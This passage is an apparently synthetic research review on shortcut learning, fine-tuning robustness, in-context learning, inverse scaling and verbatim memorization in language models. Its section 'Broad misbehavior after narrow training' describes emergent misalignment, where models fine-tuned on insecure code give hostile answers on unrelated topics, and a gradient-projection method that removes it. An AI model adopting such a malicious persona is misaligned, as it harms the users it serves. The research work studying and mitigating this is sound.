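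Other experiments rank the methods the opposite way. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods across six training domains. Last-layer training had the lowest out-of-distribution robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. These results conflict less than they seem to. A network has to change its features if they do not suit the new task, and Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can do better when the pretrained features are weaker or the change in conditions is small.

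### Averaging weights

Another remedy leaves fine-tuning as it is and combines the result with the network from before. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the combined network uses

W = (1 − α)W₀ + αW₁

where α is between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues proposed this in 2022 for zero-shot models such as CLIP. In the three-weight example, suppose the original network already has v = 1. Averaging its weights equally with the fine-tuned ones gives a network that answers 1.01 for the familiar input and 0.89 for the unfamiliar one. About half of the damage is gone, and the familiar answer is almost unchanged. In practice the original network is not perfect, so the hope is to keep most of what each network does well.

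Deep networks aren't linear, so averaging the weights of two good networks isn't guaranteed to produce a good one. Averaging works when the two networks lie in the same region of low error, which is more likely if one was produced by moderately fine-tuning the other. In *LEVI*, Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this family of methods promising in image tasks, but object that they all combine variants of one pretrained model. If that model relies on a shortcut, its variants probably do too.

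### Shortcuts in the fine-tuning data

Feature distortion can occur without any shortcut. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested what happens when the fine-tuning data contain one. Following Shah and colleagues, they joined a simple digit to a photograph and let the photograph determine the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet without labels, on sets where the digit matched the photograph's class (2 for birds, for instance) in 95%, 99% or 100% of the examples. The table gives accuracy on photographs from another collection, with digits attached at random. Guessing would score 10%.

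| Training method | 95% match | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Training from random weights | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

Full fine-tuning made the network rely more on the digit, although the pretrained features were good enough for 77% to 79% accuracy when left unchanged. With a 95% match, training the last layer first and then the rest worked best. At 99% and 100%, the second stage lowered accuracy, so even small changes to the features increased reliance on the digit. These drops were only 0.5 and 1.5 points.

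Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a good method has to limit simplicity bias as well as distortion. If the last layer already relies on the digit, fine-tuning produces little gradient for the photograph, much as in gradient starvation. They therefore made the last-layer stage harder, for example by perturbing the features in the direction that made the classifier least certain. This raised accuracy with random digits by at least two percentage points over the plain two-stage method. The gains were clear on CIFAR-10 but small or absent on the other two ordinary datasets.

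Protecting the pretrained features can also lower accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning changed the features more than the two-stage method did, yet it was more accurate on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions (74.3% against 69.2%). The best two-stage version with a harder last-layer stage closed this gap, reaching 74.4%.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) finds that pretraining can help with failures to extrapolate but might not help with failures caused by biased fine-tuning data. A cow classifier fine-tuned on daytime photographs may fail at night because it has to extrapolate, and a network pretrained on many night scenes should do better. If the cows in the fine-tuning data always stand on grass, the data favour the wrong rule, such as identifying cows by the grass. The paper describes this kind of dataset bias as a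 limitation that more pretraining data or larger models cannot overcome.

That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. RoBERTa needed fewer exceptions to give up a surface rule than models pretrained on less text. In the digit experiment, last-layer training reached 77% even when the digit matched every time and the training data therefore gave no reason to prefer the photograph. A network pretrained on photographs of objects probably represents a truck more strongly than a small digit, which may be why it relied on the photograph. This explanation doesn't extend to backgrounds, because they also fill much of the pretraining pictures. When biased data fit two rules equally well, pretraining can influence which one the network learns, but it can favor either.

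Pretraining can even add shortcuts. Roh and colleagues give the example of a duck classifier whose pretraining taught it to use backgrounds, and whose fine-tuning data contains mostly white ducks. If the background carries no signal in the fine-tuning data, the weight on it receives no gradient and stays where it was, while the weight on whiteness grows. The background weight is preserved like b₂ in the three-weight example, but here it ought to change. The fine-tuned network then relies on both background and whiteness. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products, it did worse under changed conditions than both the pretrained model and a model trained from random weights.

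### Accidental correlations in assistants

Post-training gives language models many chances to learn such correlations, because developers combine separate datasets, each meant to teach one behavior. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found the sources of several odd habits of Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. The institute has published the roughly 940,000 examples used for Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

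The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, 85% of them in a single programming collection. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. Another collection teaches it to reject false premises, using about 250 questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to wrongly deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

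Murray and colleagues trained new models to test what caused the wrong denials. Removing the training examples with false premises reduced them, and so did adding questions of the same form with true premises. The same remedy worked for word overlap.

Tülu 3 also permits one of the best-controlled comparisons of size in this area, because its versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same supervised data and have very similar later training. Murray and colleagues took ordinary prompts, added the accidental trigger, and measured how much more often the associated habit appeared. They compared three habits across the sizes:

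- very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- code without any introduction after the phrase "Write a Python function"
- a particular format for mathematical solutions when the problem includes a character's backstory

The smallest model overfitted these correlations most consistently, but all three sizes learned them, and Murray and colleagues saw no obvious pattern. Three correlations in one family of models are too few to rule out a modest benefit of size, but they make it unlikely that a fiftyfold increase in parameters removes the problem. Larger models also did not rely less on sentence patterns in the OLMo-2 experiments.

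Later training does not reliably remove the habits either. The 8-billion-parameter model went through preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Some habits became stronger and others weaker, but they generally persisted.

Murray and colleagues also searched for misplaced habits in commercial models of late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. On the prompts the search produced, unjustified contradictions appeared in 52% of responses from Haiku, 39% from Sonnet 4.5 and 9% from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model of that generation. For unnecessary code, the figures were 28%, 15% and 32%. The search deliberately looks for failures, so these are not rates in normal use, and the three models may differ in their training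 data.

### Broad misbehavior after narrow training

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as shortcut learning. Every training example combines the task of writing insecure code with a hidden factor, the malicious character of the imagined author, so fine-tuning strengthens both.

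Their account describes a model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over the characters p that the model might adopt:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) × P(p | x)

Before fine-tuning, P(p | x) depends on the prompt, so a child's question leads the model to answer like a teacher. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious character for all prompts, including those unrelated to code. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues found that the broad misbehavior did not appear when the data presented the same insecure code as teaching material.

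Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the hidden factor pushes the weights in nearly the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. They also assume that the factor produces the larger gradient, because a pretrained model does not expect code to come with malice. Under these assumptions, they prove that the main direction of the total weight change closely matches the direction of the factor:

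overlap ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − (a term that shrinks as 1/√N)

Here a is the average strength of the factor's gradient, m is the size of the average task gradient, r is the number of directions the task spreads over, and N is the number of examples. If a is five times m and r is 16, the overlap is at least 0.9 when N is large.

This suggests a way to remove the factor without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the model once, find the main direction of change in each adjusted layer, and discard the fine-tuned model. They then fine-tune again from the start, deleting that direction from every gradient. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, after ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of answers to general questions were misaligned with incoherent answers excluded, and 59.1% with them included. With the direction deleted, both figures were 0.0%, and the rate of insecure code on the original task fell only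 from 93.9% to 92.3%.

The method also worked, though less completely, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 2.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, and deleting the direction reduced this to 0.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on right-leaning financial discussions from Reddit raised its probability of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, but only to 0.397 with the direction deleted.

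These results are good evidence that the broad behavior is partly separable from the task, as the shortcut account requires, but weaker evidence that the model adopts the malicious character because it is simple. A change in a single direction is simple in the sense of being low-rank, but the proof relies on the character being unexpected as much as on its being simple. The experiments cannot show an effect of size, since the 32-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models learned different tasks.

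### How much survives, and whether size helps

Fine-tuning erodes the robustness gained from pretraining, and the digit experiment gives a rough estimate of how much. If the gain is the accuracy from training only the last layer of the pretrained network minus the accuracy from training from random weights, full fine-tuning kept about 69% of it when 5% of the training pictures were exceptions to the shortcut, 36% when 1% were, and 25% when none were. The true shares could be lower, because training only the last layer may not extract everything the pretrained features offer.

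Fine-tuning reduces robustness most when the fine-tuning data contain few exceptions, or when the last layer starts from random weights and the new conditions differ greatly from the training data. When the pretrained features fit the new task poorly, fine-tuning can reduce robustness only slightly or even increase it. Effective robustness usually peaks earlier in fine-tuning than ordinary accuracy does.

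It is much harder to tell whether larger models lose less robustness. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of JFT-pretrained ResNet on ImageNet and found that the larger ones reached higher peaks of effective robustness, so they had more to lose as it declined with further fine-tuning. Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after full fine-tuning, so some benefit of size does survive. They did not measure how robust the networks' features were beforehand, so the share each size lost is unknown. The Tülu 3 comparison shows no clear trend, and most of the experiments on distortion used a single size, ResNet-50.

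A direct test would fine-tune several sizes of one pretrained family on the same biased data, with and without training the last layer first, and compare each model's accuracy with what it reaches when only the last layer is trained. The linear theory gives a reason to expect the fine-tuning method to matter more for larger models. If their pretrained features are better, full fine-tuning from a random last layer should fall further behind training only the last layer when the test data differ greatly from the training data.

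## Examples in the prompt: do larger language models follow simple cues more or less?

Fine-tuning teaches a model a task by changing its weights. Language models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, the text they receive before answering. Researchers call this in-context learning. A prompt might contain four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth without a label. The model's answer is the label to which it assigns the higher probability. The model's weights don't change, so the examples don't affect later prompts.

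Four labeled film reviews in a prompt can fit many rules. If both positive reviews mention an actor and neither negative one does, "mentions an actor" fits as well as "praises the film". A model can only choose between these rules by drawing on its pretraining. Published results seem to disagree on whether larger models follow simple cues, such as the mention of an actor, more often.

### Planted triggers

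Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in prompts with four examples. They added a trigger, either a common word or a neutral sentence, to the end of the examples with one particular label, so that both the trigger and the meaning of the text predicted the label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label and measured how far accuracy fell. The models classified film reviews (two datasets), product reviews and offensive posts. When the triggers were only in the prompt, accuracy changed by less than seven points, so the triggers did not simply confuse the models.

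Tang and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta. The larger GPT-2's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 22.0% on one set of film reviews, far below the 50% that guessing would give. They conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The table averages their OPT results over the four datasets.

| Parameters | Ordinary test texts | With trigger word | With trigger sentence |
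|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 71.1% | 57.1% |

The averages support the conclusion only weakly. The trigger sentence lowered every OPT model's accuracy by about 30 points, and the two larger models still ended up slightly more accurate than the two smaller ones. The trigger word lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points in the three smaller models and by 19 in the largest, so the trend within OPT comes mostly from one model and one kind of trigger. The comparison between the GPT-2 models is also hard to interpret because the smaller one was right about half the time on ordinary reviews. It had apparently not learned the task, so a trigger word could not lower its accuracy much.

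Results on another task suggest the opposite. The models had to find the director's name in a text about a film. Triggers surrounded the director's name in the examples but an actor's name in the test. When the trigger was a word, accuracy dropped by 15.6 points in the smallest OPT model and 6.6 points in the largest. Without the trigger, all four OPT models were about equally accurate (81% to 83%). Tang and colleagues nonetheless report that larger models do worse on this kind of task too.

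They also found that in prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example lowered accuracy more than triggers in four. This suggests that the models were not weighing evidence for competing rules. The models may instead have copied the label of the example that ended like the test text, which doesn't require a rule.

### Flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tests models on prompts whose examples contradict what the models learned in pretraining. The examples label praise "negative" and criticism "positive", but the models' answers are scored by the normal labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy. If a model that normally scores 80% reverses every answer to match the examples, its score falls to 20%.

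Small models' accuracy barely changed, even when every label in the prompt was flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly adopted the flipped labels. The original GPT-3 models, including Davinci, fell only to chance.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no hint about the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, so the small models had been relying on the meaning of the label words. On one sentence-inference task, Google's PaLM did better than guessing only at its largest size, 540 billion parameters, and not at 8 or 62 billion. PaLM gives the clearest evidence about size, because its three versions had the same training data. OpenAI has not published the sizes of several of the other models, so Wei and colleagues assumed how they ranked by size.

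Post-training complicates the trend. PaLM models fine-tuned to follow instructions were better than the originals at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". But when all the labels were swapped, their accuracy never fell below chance, while the originals' fell as low as 31%. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with the longest prompts. Knowledge from pretraining evidently continues to affect a model's answers after it has seen many contrary examples.

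### Why following the examples can look like shortcut reliance

A model may show a larger drop on the trigger test because it favors triggers more or because it learns more from the prompt. Suppose a model takes its rule from the examples in a share w of cases and otherwise relies on pretraining. When it uses the examples, it picks the trigger over the meaning in a share t of cases. Its reliance on the trigger is then w × t. If t stays at 0.4 while w rises from 0.25 to 0.75, reliance rises from 10% to 30%, although the model is no more likely to pick the trigger when it uses the examples. A small model that ignores the examples would look robust to triggers, but it would also be unable to learn labels such as "foo" and "bar" from the prompt.

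Nothing in Tang and colleagues' prompts showed that the trigger was the wrong rule. Only the label words and pretraining gave a model reason to use the meaning instead, and Wei and colleagues' largest models were the best at overriding both. This explanation is less certain for the model sizes Tang and colleagues tested, because even GPT-3 Davinci, which has over ten times the parameters of their largest OPT model, did not adopt swapped labels. But accuracy with "foo" and "bar" also rose with size among smaller models, so w could have grown across the OPT family.

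Adding exceptions to the prompt would help separate the two explanations. If one negative review also contains the trigger, the trigger no longer fits every example. A model that learns faithfully from the examples should then rely on the trigger less, while a model with a strong bias toward triggers should not. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether t changes with size.

### Misleading examples in the Inverse Scaling Prize

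Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as models get larger or train on more data. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks with this property. It drew 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. The organisers measured scale by the amount of computation used in training, so their results combine the effects of model size and training data. They also tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which made it harder for entrants to win by tailoring a task to the quirks of GPT-3.

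In two of the winning tasks, the examples in the prompt are all labeled correctly but also fit a wrong rule. In Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking. In the examples, people who take good bets win and people who take bad bets lose, so judging a bet by its outcome gives the same answers as judging it by its expected value. In the final question, the two answers differ. For instance, someone might accept a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $20, and happen to win. The correct answer is still that the bet was not worth taking.

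In Repetitive Algebra, many of the worked examples have the same answer as the final question, but the last example has a different one. A model gets the question wrong if it copies the most recent answer, but can get it right without doing any algebra by copying the most common one. Tang and colleagues likewise found that triggers had the most effect at the end of the prompt.

Hindsight Neglect resembles the trigger test because judging a bet by its outcome and judging it by its expected value both fit every example, and the outcome is the easier cue. Larger models may do worse because they pick up the pattern in the examples more readily. But the prompt also asks whether the bet was worth taking, which gives a reason to prefer the expected value. A wrong answer is therefore clearer evidence of shortcut reliance than it would be in a trigger prompt with only reviews and labels. People hired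 to check a sample of the questions agreed with the intended answers every time.

The prize task Resisting Correction tests the opposite tendency by asking the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually do, but larger ones more often correct the mistake. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to larger models relying more on pretraining and less on the prompt, which seems to contradict the flipped-label results. But Wei and colleagues gave 16 examples per label that all contradicted the label's normal meaning. The examples in Resisting Correction are ordinary sentences that fit both "copy exactly" and "write the usual version", so only the instruction favours copying.

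McKenzie and colleagues warn that scoring models against wrong answers can mislead, since a set of true-or-false questions with the labels switched would almost certainly show inverse scaling. Wei and colleagues' flipped-label scores fall with model size in much the same way, because larger models learn better from the examples and so give more answers that the normal labels count as wrong.

On several prize tasks, accuracy fell with model size and then rose again in larger PaLM models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) notes that the recovery was often incomplete. The largest model frequently did no better than the smallest, and even the best model was often close to guessing. Four tasks kept getting worse with size in the standard test, although worked examples or step-by-step reasoning could change the trend. Because the contest asked for examples of inverse scaling, its results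 can't show how common it is.

### Choosing the simple rule when two rules fit

The trigger tests used models already trained on large amounts of text, so nobody knows exactly which rules those models assign high probability. Deora and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks where they controlled how likely each rule was. In one task, a random rule generated each sequence of symbols, with the next symbol depending on either the last symbol or the last three. A three-symbol rule can ignore the two earlier symbols, so three-symbol rules can produce any sequence that a one-symbol rule can.

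After training on equal numbers of simple and complex sequences, the transformer used one-symbol statistics for the simple ones and three-symbol statistics for the complex ones, rather than defaulting to the more flexible class. In a second task, the transformer learned to predict a number from a list of inputs, and the simple rules used only the first half of the inputs. With 20 inputs and 15 examples, a rule using all the inputs and a rule using half of them both fit the examples perfectly, and the transformer's predictions followed the simpler rule.

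Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. An ideal predictor weighs each class of rules by the probability that it gives to the whole sequence. For a rule that looks back s symbols, that probability is approximately

log P(sequence | s) ≈ fit − ½ × Vˢ(V − 1) × log T

Here V is the number of different symbols, T is the length of the sequence, and "fit" is the log-probability of the sequence under the best rule of that kind. Vˢ(V − 1) is the number of values needed to specify a rule. With three symbols, a one-symbol rule needs 6 values and a three-symbol rule needs 54. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalties are about 17 and 154. The three-symbol rule usually fits a little better by chance, which offsets about 24 points of the 137-point difference in penalties, but the simple class is still favored by a factor of roughly 10⁴⁹.

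The simple class is favored because the complex class spreads its probability over many more possible sequences and so gives less to each one. This does not require simple rules to have a higher prior probability. When a sequence does depend on three symbols, the gain in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of T, so the complex class is soon favored instead.

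This preference came from the training mixture. Transformers trained only on three-symbol rules did not switch to one-symbol statistics when given simple sequences, although that would have been simpler. A larger share of simple sequences in training also made the three-symbol rules harder to learn.

Size mostly affected whether a transformer could learn the complex rule. The narrowest six-layer network learned simple sequences but not complex ones. All the wider networks learned both, and learned faster as their width increased. A small model can therefore appear to have a stronger simplicity bias because it has learned only the simple rule. The larger models still chose the simple rule when both fit, but switched to the complex rule when the sequence required it.

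Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with strings of five to seven bits. One rule copies the first bit, and the other takes the majority of three bits, such as the second, fourth and fifth. The string 11001 gives 1 under both rules, while 01010 gives 0 under the copying rule and 1 under the majority rule. When every example fitted both rules, GPT-4 followed the copying rule on strings where the two differed. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed with that rule more often.

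The test shows which rule GPT-4 preferred but not how strongly, because it recorded only the most probable answer. With five bits, there are five rules that copy a bit and ten that take a majority of three. A predictor that considers both families equally likely would favour a particular copying rule over a particular majority rule by 2 to 1, or by 5 to 1 with seven bits. Comparing the probabilities that models of different sizes assign to each answer would measure the preference for simple hypotheses directly, and would avoid some of the difficulties in interpreting GPT-3's probabilities for number sequences.

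A trigger is also a simple rule that fits every example. Models that follow it in Tang and colleagues' prompts could be doing what Deora and colleagues describe as Occam's razor, but on a test set where the simple rule gives the wrong answer.

### Stating the simplest explanation

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* tests whether models can find a simple rule and write it down, which is harder than following one. Each question gives a partial hierarchy of invented creatures, some of their properties and a list of observations, and the model has to supply the missing facts. An answer is valid if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it also matches the simplest explanation.

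The benchmark measures an explanation's quality by how many times, on average, each of its proposed facts is used in deriving the observations, relative to the best explanation. In one example, the best explanation has three facts, each used three times. A second explanation replaces "all rodents are mammals" with separate statements about rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary one about cats. Its five facts are used ten times in total, an average of two, so its quality is 2/3.

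All the models were more than 80% accurate when one fact was missing from a hierarchy with a single level. When several facts were missing, every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80% accuracy with one level to below 50% with two. The average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5 between those two cases. With four levels, the models gave valid explanations at least 20% of the time but rarely gave the simplest one. Eight worked examples as deep as the test problem improved the results for three and four levels, but examples of simpler problems helped little.

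The revised version of the paper includes GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. GPT-5.4 and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In many tests with shallow hierarchies, they gave valid explanations almost every time but the simplest explanation noticeably less often. The gap persisted in deeper hierarchies.

These failures do not show that the models prefer complicated rules, because a model could strongly favour simple hypotheses and still fail to find the simplest one. Finding it requires searching through combinations of facts, and the common errors included reversing a relationship, inventing creatures and repeating an observation as its own explanation. The models differ in training as well as size, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of size.

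### Longer reasoning and plausible but weak cues

Developers can also let a model use more computation to answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how much text models wrote while reasoning. In one task, the models predicted the grades of 500 students from their study hours, sleep, stress and other habits. Study hours had by far the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73.

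When predicting grades without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours if it answered immediately. As its reasoning grew longer, its errors increased and its predictions depended more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but are only weakly related to grades in this dataset. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with longer reasoning, but Qwen3-32B improved, and several other models showed no clear trend. When the models chose how long to reason, most trends were flat or noisy.

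Adding 8 or 16 students with their actual grades to the prompt reduced every model's errors. With these examples, Claude Opus 4's predictions tracked study hours closely however long it reasoned. Gema and colleagues found that the models looked for the most similar students and based their predictions on them. Copying from similar examples could also explain why a single trigger is effective. Copying helps when the examples contain evidence against a weak cue, but it hurts when the most similar example carries a misleading cue.

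Another of their tasks shows that a cue can lead to an unnecessarily complicated answer. They wrote trivial counting questions that resembled famous puzzles, such as one about shared birthdays that asked only how many rooms there were. The resemblance acted as a shortcut to a memorised method, and models tried to apply the famous puzzle's complicated solution. Adding irrelevant sentences made the puzzle harder to recognise and generally raised accuracy, most clearly for o3.

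Performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks declined little with longer reasoning, so extra reasoning seems to have a different effect from extra training. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, while the trigger and flipped-label experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Only the benchmark with the invented creatures has results for a 2026 model, and it tests whether models can state the simplest rule, not whether they follow a planted trigger.

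## Memorized text: how verbatim recall grows with model size

Larger language models reproduce more of their training data word for word, but this doesn't necessarily mean that simplicity bias weakens with size. Although a page of a novel takes many more bits to describe than a simple pattern does, models reproduce text for several reasons, some of which are compatible with a strong preference for simple patterns. For example, memorizing can improve accuracy on new data, though researchers have studied this mostly in classifiers.

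### Why rare examples can be worth memorizing

Feldman points out that a learner cannot tell whether an example it has seen only once belongs to a kind that will recur. Suppose a learner has 1,000 training examples. Common kinds make up 60% of the data. Another 20% consists of 200 uncommon kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the last 20% consists of 20,000 very rare kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. On average, about 74 uncommon kinds and 198 very rare kinds will appear exactly once in training. Those 74 uncommon kinds make up 7.4% of new data, while the 198 very rare kinds make up only 0.2%, so memorizing the very rare ones is almost useless. But because the learner cannot separate the two groups, it has to memorize all 272 examples to gain the 7.4 percentage points from the uncommon kinds.

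Feldman's theorem puts a price on each example that a learner refuses to fit:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in training. In the illustration it is about 0.28/n, where n is the number of training examples. In Feldman's example with 50,000 kinds, it is at least 0.47/n, about five times the frequency of the rarest kind. If few kinds have a frequency near 1/n, τ₁ is negligible, and so is the benefit of memorizing.

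The same reasoning covers some mislabeled examples. If a picture is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely to be right than any other, the best policy is to memorize the label, even though it will sometimes be wrong. When there are many other pictures of that kind, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorizing a wrong label can do harm.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. Measuring memorization directly would mean retraining a network many times for each example left out, so they instead trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

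About 32% of the ImageNet pictures scored 0.3 or more on Feldman's measure of memorization. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized pictures were therefore more useful than average, even though some were outliers or mislabeled. Memorization played a much smaller role in MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples.

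Feldman and Zhang also looked for individual training pictures that strongly affected how well a model classified a particular test picture. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 2.9% of the test pictures, most of which depended on only one training picture. The two pictures in a pair usually looked alike, as the theory predicts for two members of a rare kind.

This is good evidence that the long tail matters, but the removal experiment overstates the case for memorization itself. Deleting a picture also removes whatever it teaches about common features, so part of the 3.4 points may have nothing to do with memorized labels. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks, and a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts its results as support. The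 survey also says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets.

### Recall in language models

Researchers mostly measure extractable memorization in language models. They split a passage into a prefix p and a suffix s, give the model p, and usually have it generate the most probable token at each step. The passage counts as extractable if the output matches s exactly.

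Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that extractable memorization increases log-linearly with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the prefix. Multiplying the number of parameters by a fixed factor therefore adds about the same amount of recall each time. If going from 1 to 10 billion parameters added half a percentage point, going from 10 to 100 billion would add about another half point. They expected memorization to get worse as models grew, at least without active countermeasures, but found that the pattern was more complicated across model families.

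Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families with public training data. They gave each model 32 tokens and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. Recall rose nearly log-linearly with size within the families, but differed up to a hundredfold between families. Training data can matter more than size. StarCoder, which trained only on program code, recalled nearly 10% of the sampled passages. At the same size, OLMo 3 recalled a smaller share than OLMo 2, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OLMo 3's larger training set.

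Larger models also recalled different material. Computer code and other highly structured text made up most of what many of the models recalled, but the share of ordinary prose grew with size:

| Family | Smaller model | Share of prose | Larger model | Share of prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 billion | 5.5% | 12 billion | 8.6% |
| OLMo 1 | 1 billion | 10.6% | 7 billion | 15.7% |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 billion | 21.9% | 13 billion | 28.1% |
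| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 45.6% | 32 billion | 48.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 44.7% | 32 billion | 47.7% |

The shares aren't comparable between model families because the researchers counted a mixed category in OLMo 2 as prose. Within a family, larger models also recalled passages made of less frequent tokens. Both trends fit the idea that larger models learn more of the rare text in their training data.

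### Copies with small changes

Exact matching misses a passage that differs from the original by a comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, therefore count a 50-token suffix as recalled if the model's output needs at most five token edits to match it. Because models normally choose words with some randomness, they call a passage extractable if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it or a near copy. This is a demanding standard, since an exact copy reaches 0.1% only if the geometric mean of the 50 token probabilities is about 87% or more.

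Adding up the probabilities of all near copies is impractical because changing just two tokens gives over a trillion variants. Cooper and colleagues keep only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of the near copies among the results. This sum can miss some copies, so it is a lower bound on their total probability.

They applied the method to three sizes of Llama 2 and the text of *The Great Gatsby*. The number of extractable sequences rose from 240 at 7 billion parameters to 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion, or roughly 39% of the sequences tested. The increase at 70 billion is far larger than a log-linear trend from the first two sizes would predict. The book is famous and probably appears many times in web data, so its growth curve may not be typical.

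The usual test, exact matching of a model's most probable output, also underestimates recall more in larger models. In OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, it found 0.61% of a sample of Wikipedia passages from the training data, while the near-verbatim method extracted 2.57%. The gap was smaller in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Published curves based on exact matching may therefore understate how fast recall grows.

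The effect of model size on how closely models stick to the original wording varies across the models and texts studied. For each extractable passage, Cooper and colleagues calculated what share of the probability fell on the exact text. This share fell substantially with size for Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, partly because the largest model tended to make small changes to the passages that only it could reproduce. The share rose slightly for OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, though it stayed very low, and rose sharply for Pythia on the Enron emails.

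### Recalled or merely predictable

A model can complete a training passage correctly without having stored it. After "The murder was committed by", a model might write "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, separate the two cases with Bayes' rule:

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

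A suffix s can be probable after a prefix p because s is probable in general, so that P(s) is high, or because s is tied to p in particular, so that the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) is high. Their metric counts a passage as memorized only if P(s | p) and this ratio each exceed a threshold. To estimate P(s), they average the probability the model assigns to s after each of 5,000 random prefixes from the training data.

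If a model gives a name a 30% chance after its original prefix and a 10% chance after random prefixes, the ratio is 3, and the model predicts the name mostly because it is common. If the chance after random prefixes is 0.01%, the ratio is 3,000. In the experiments, the ratio was 2.9 for the end of "is a tributary to Saginaw Bay" and 3,358 for the end of "misguided members of the Autonomie Club".

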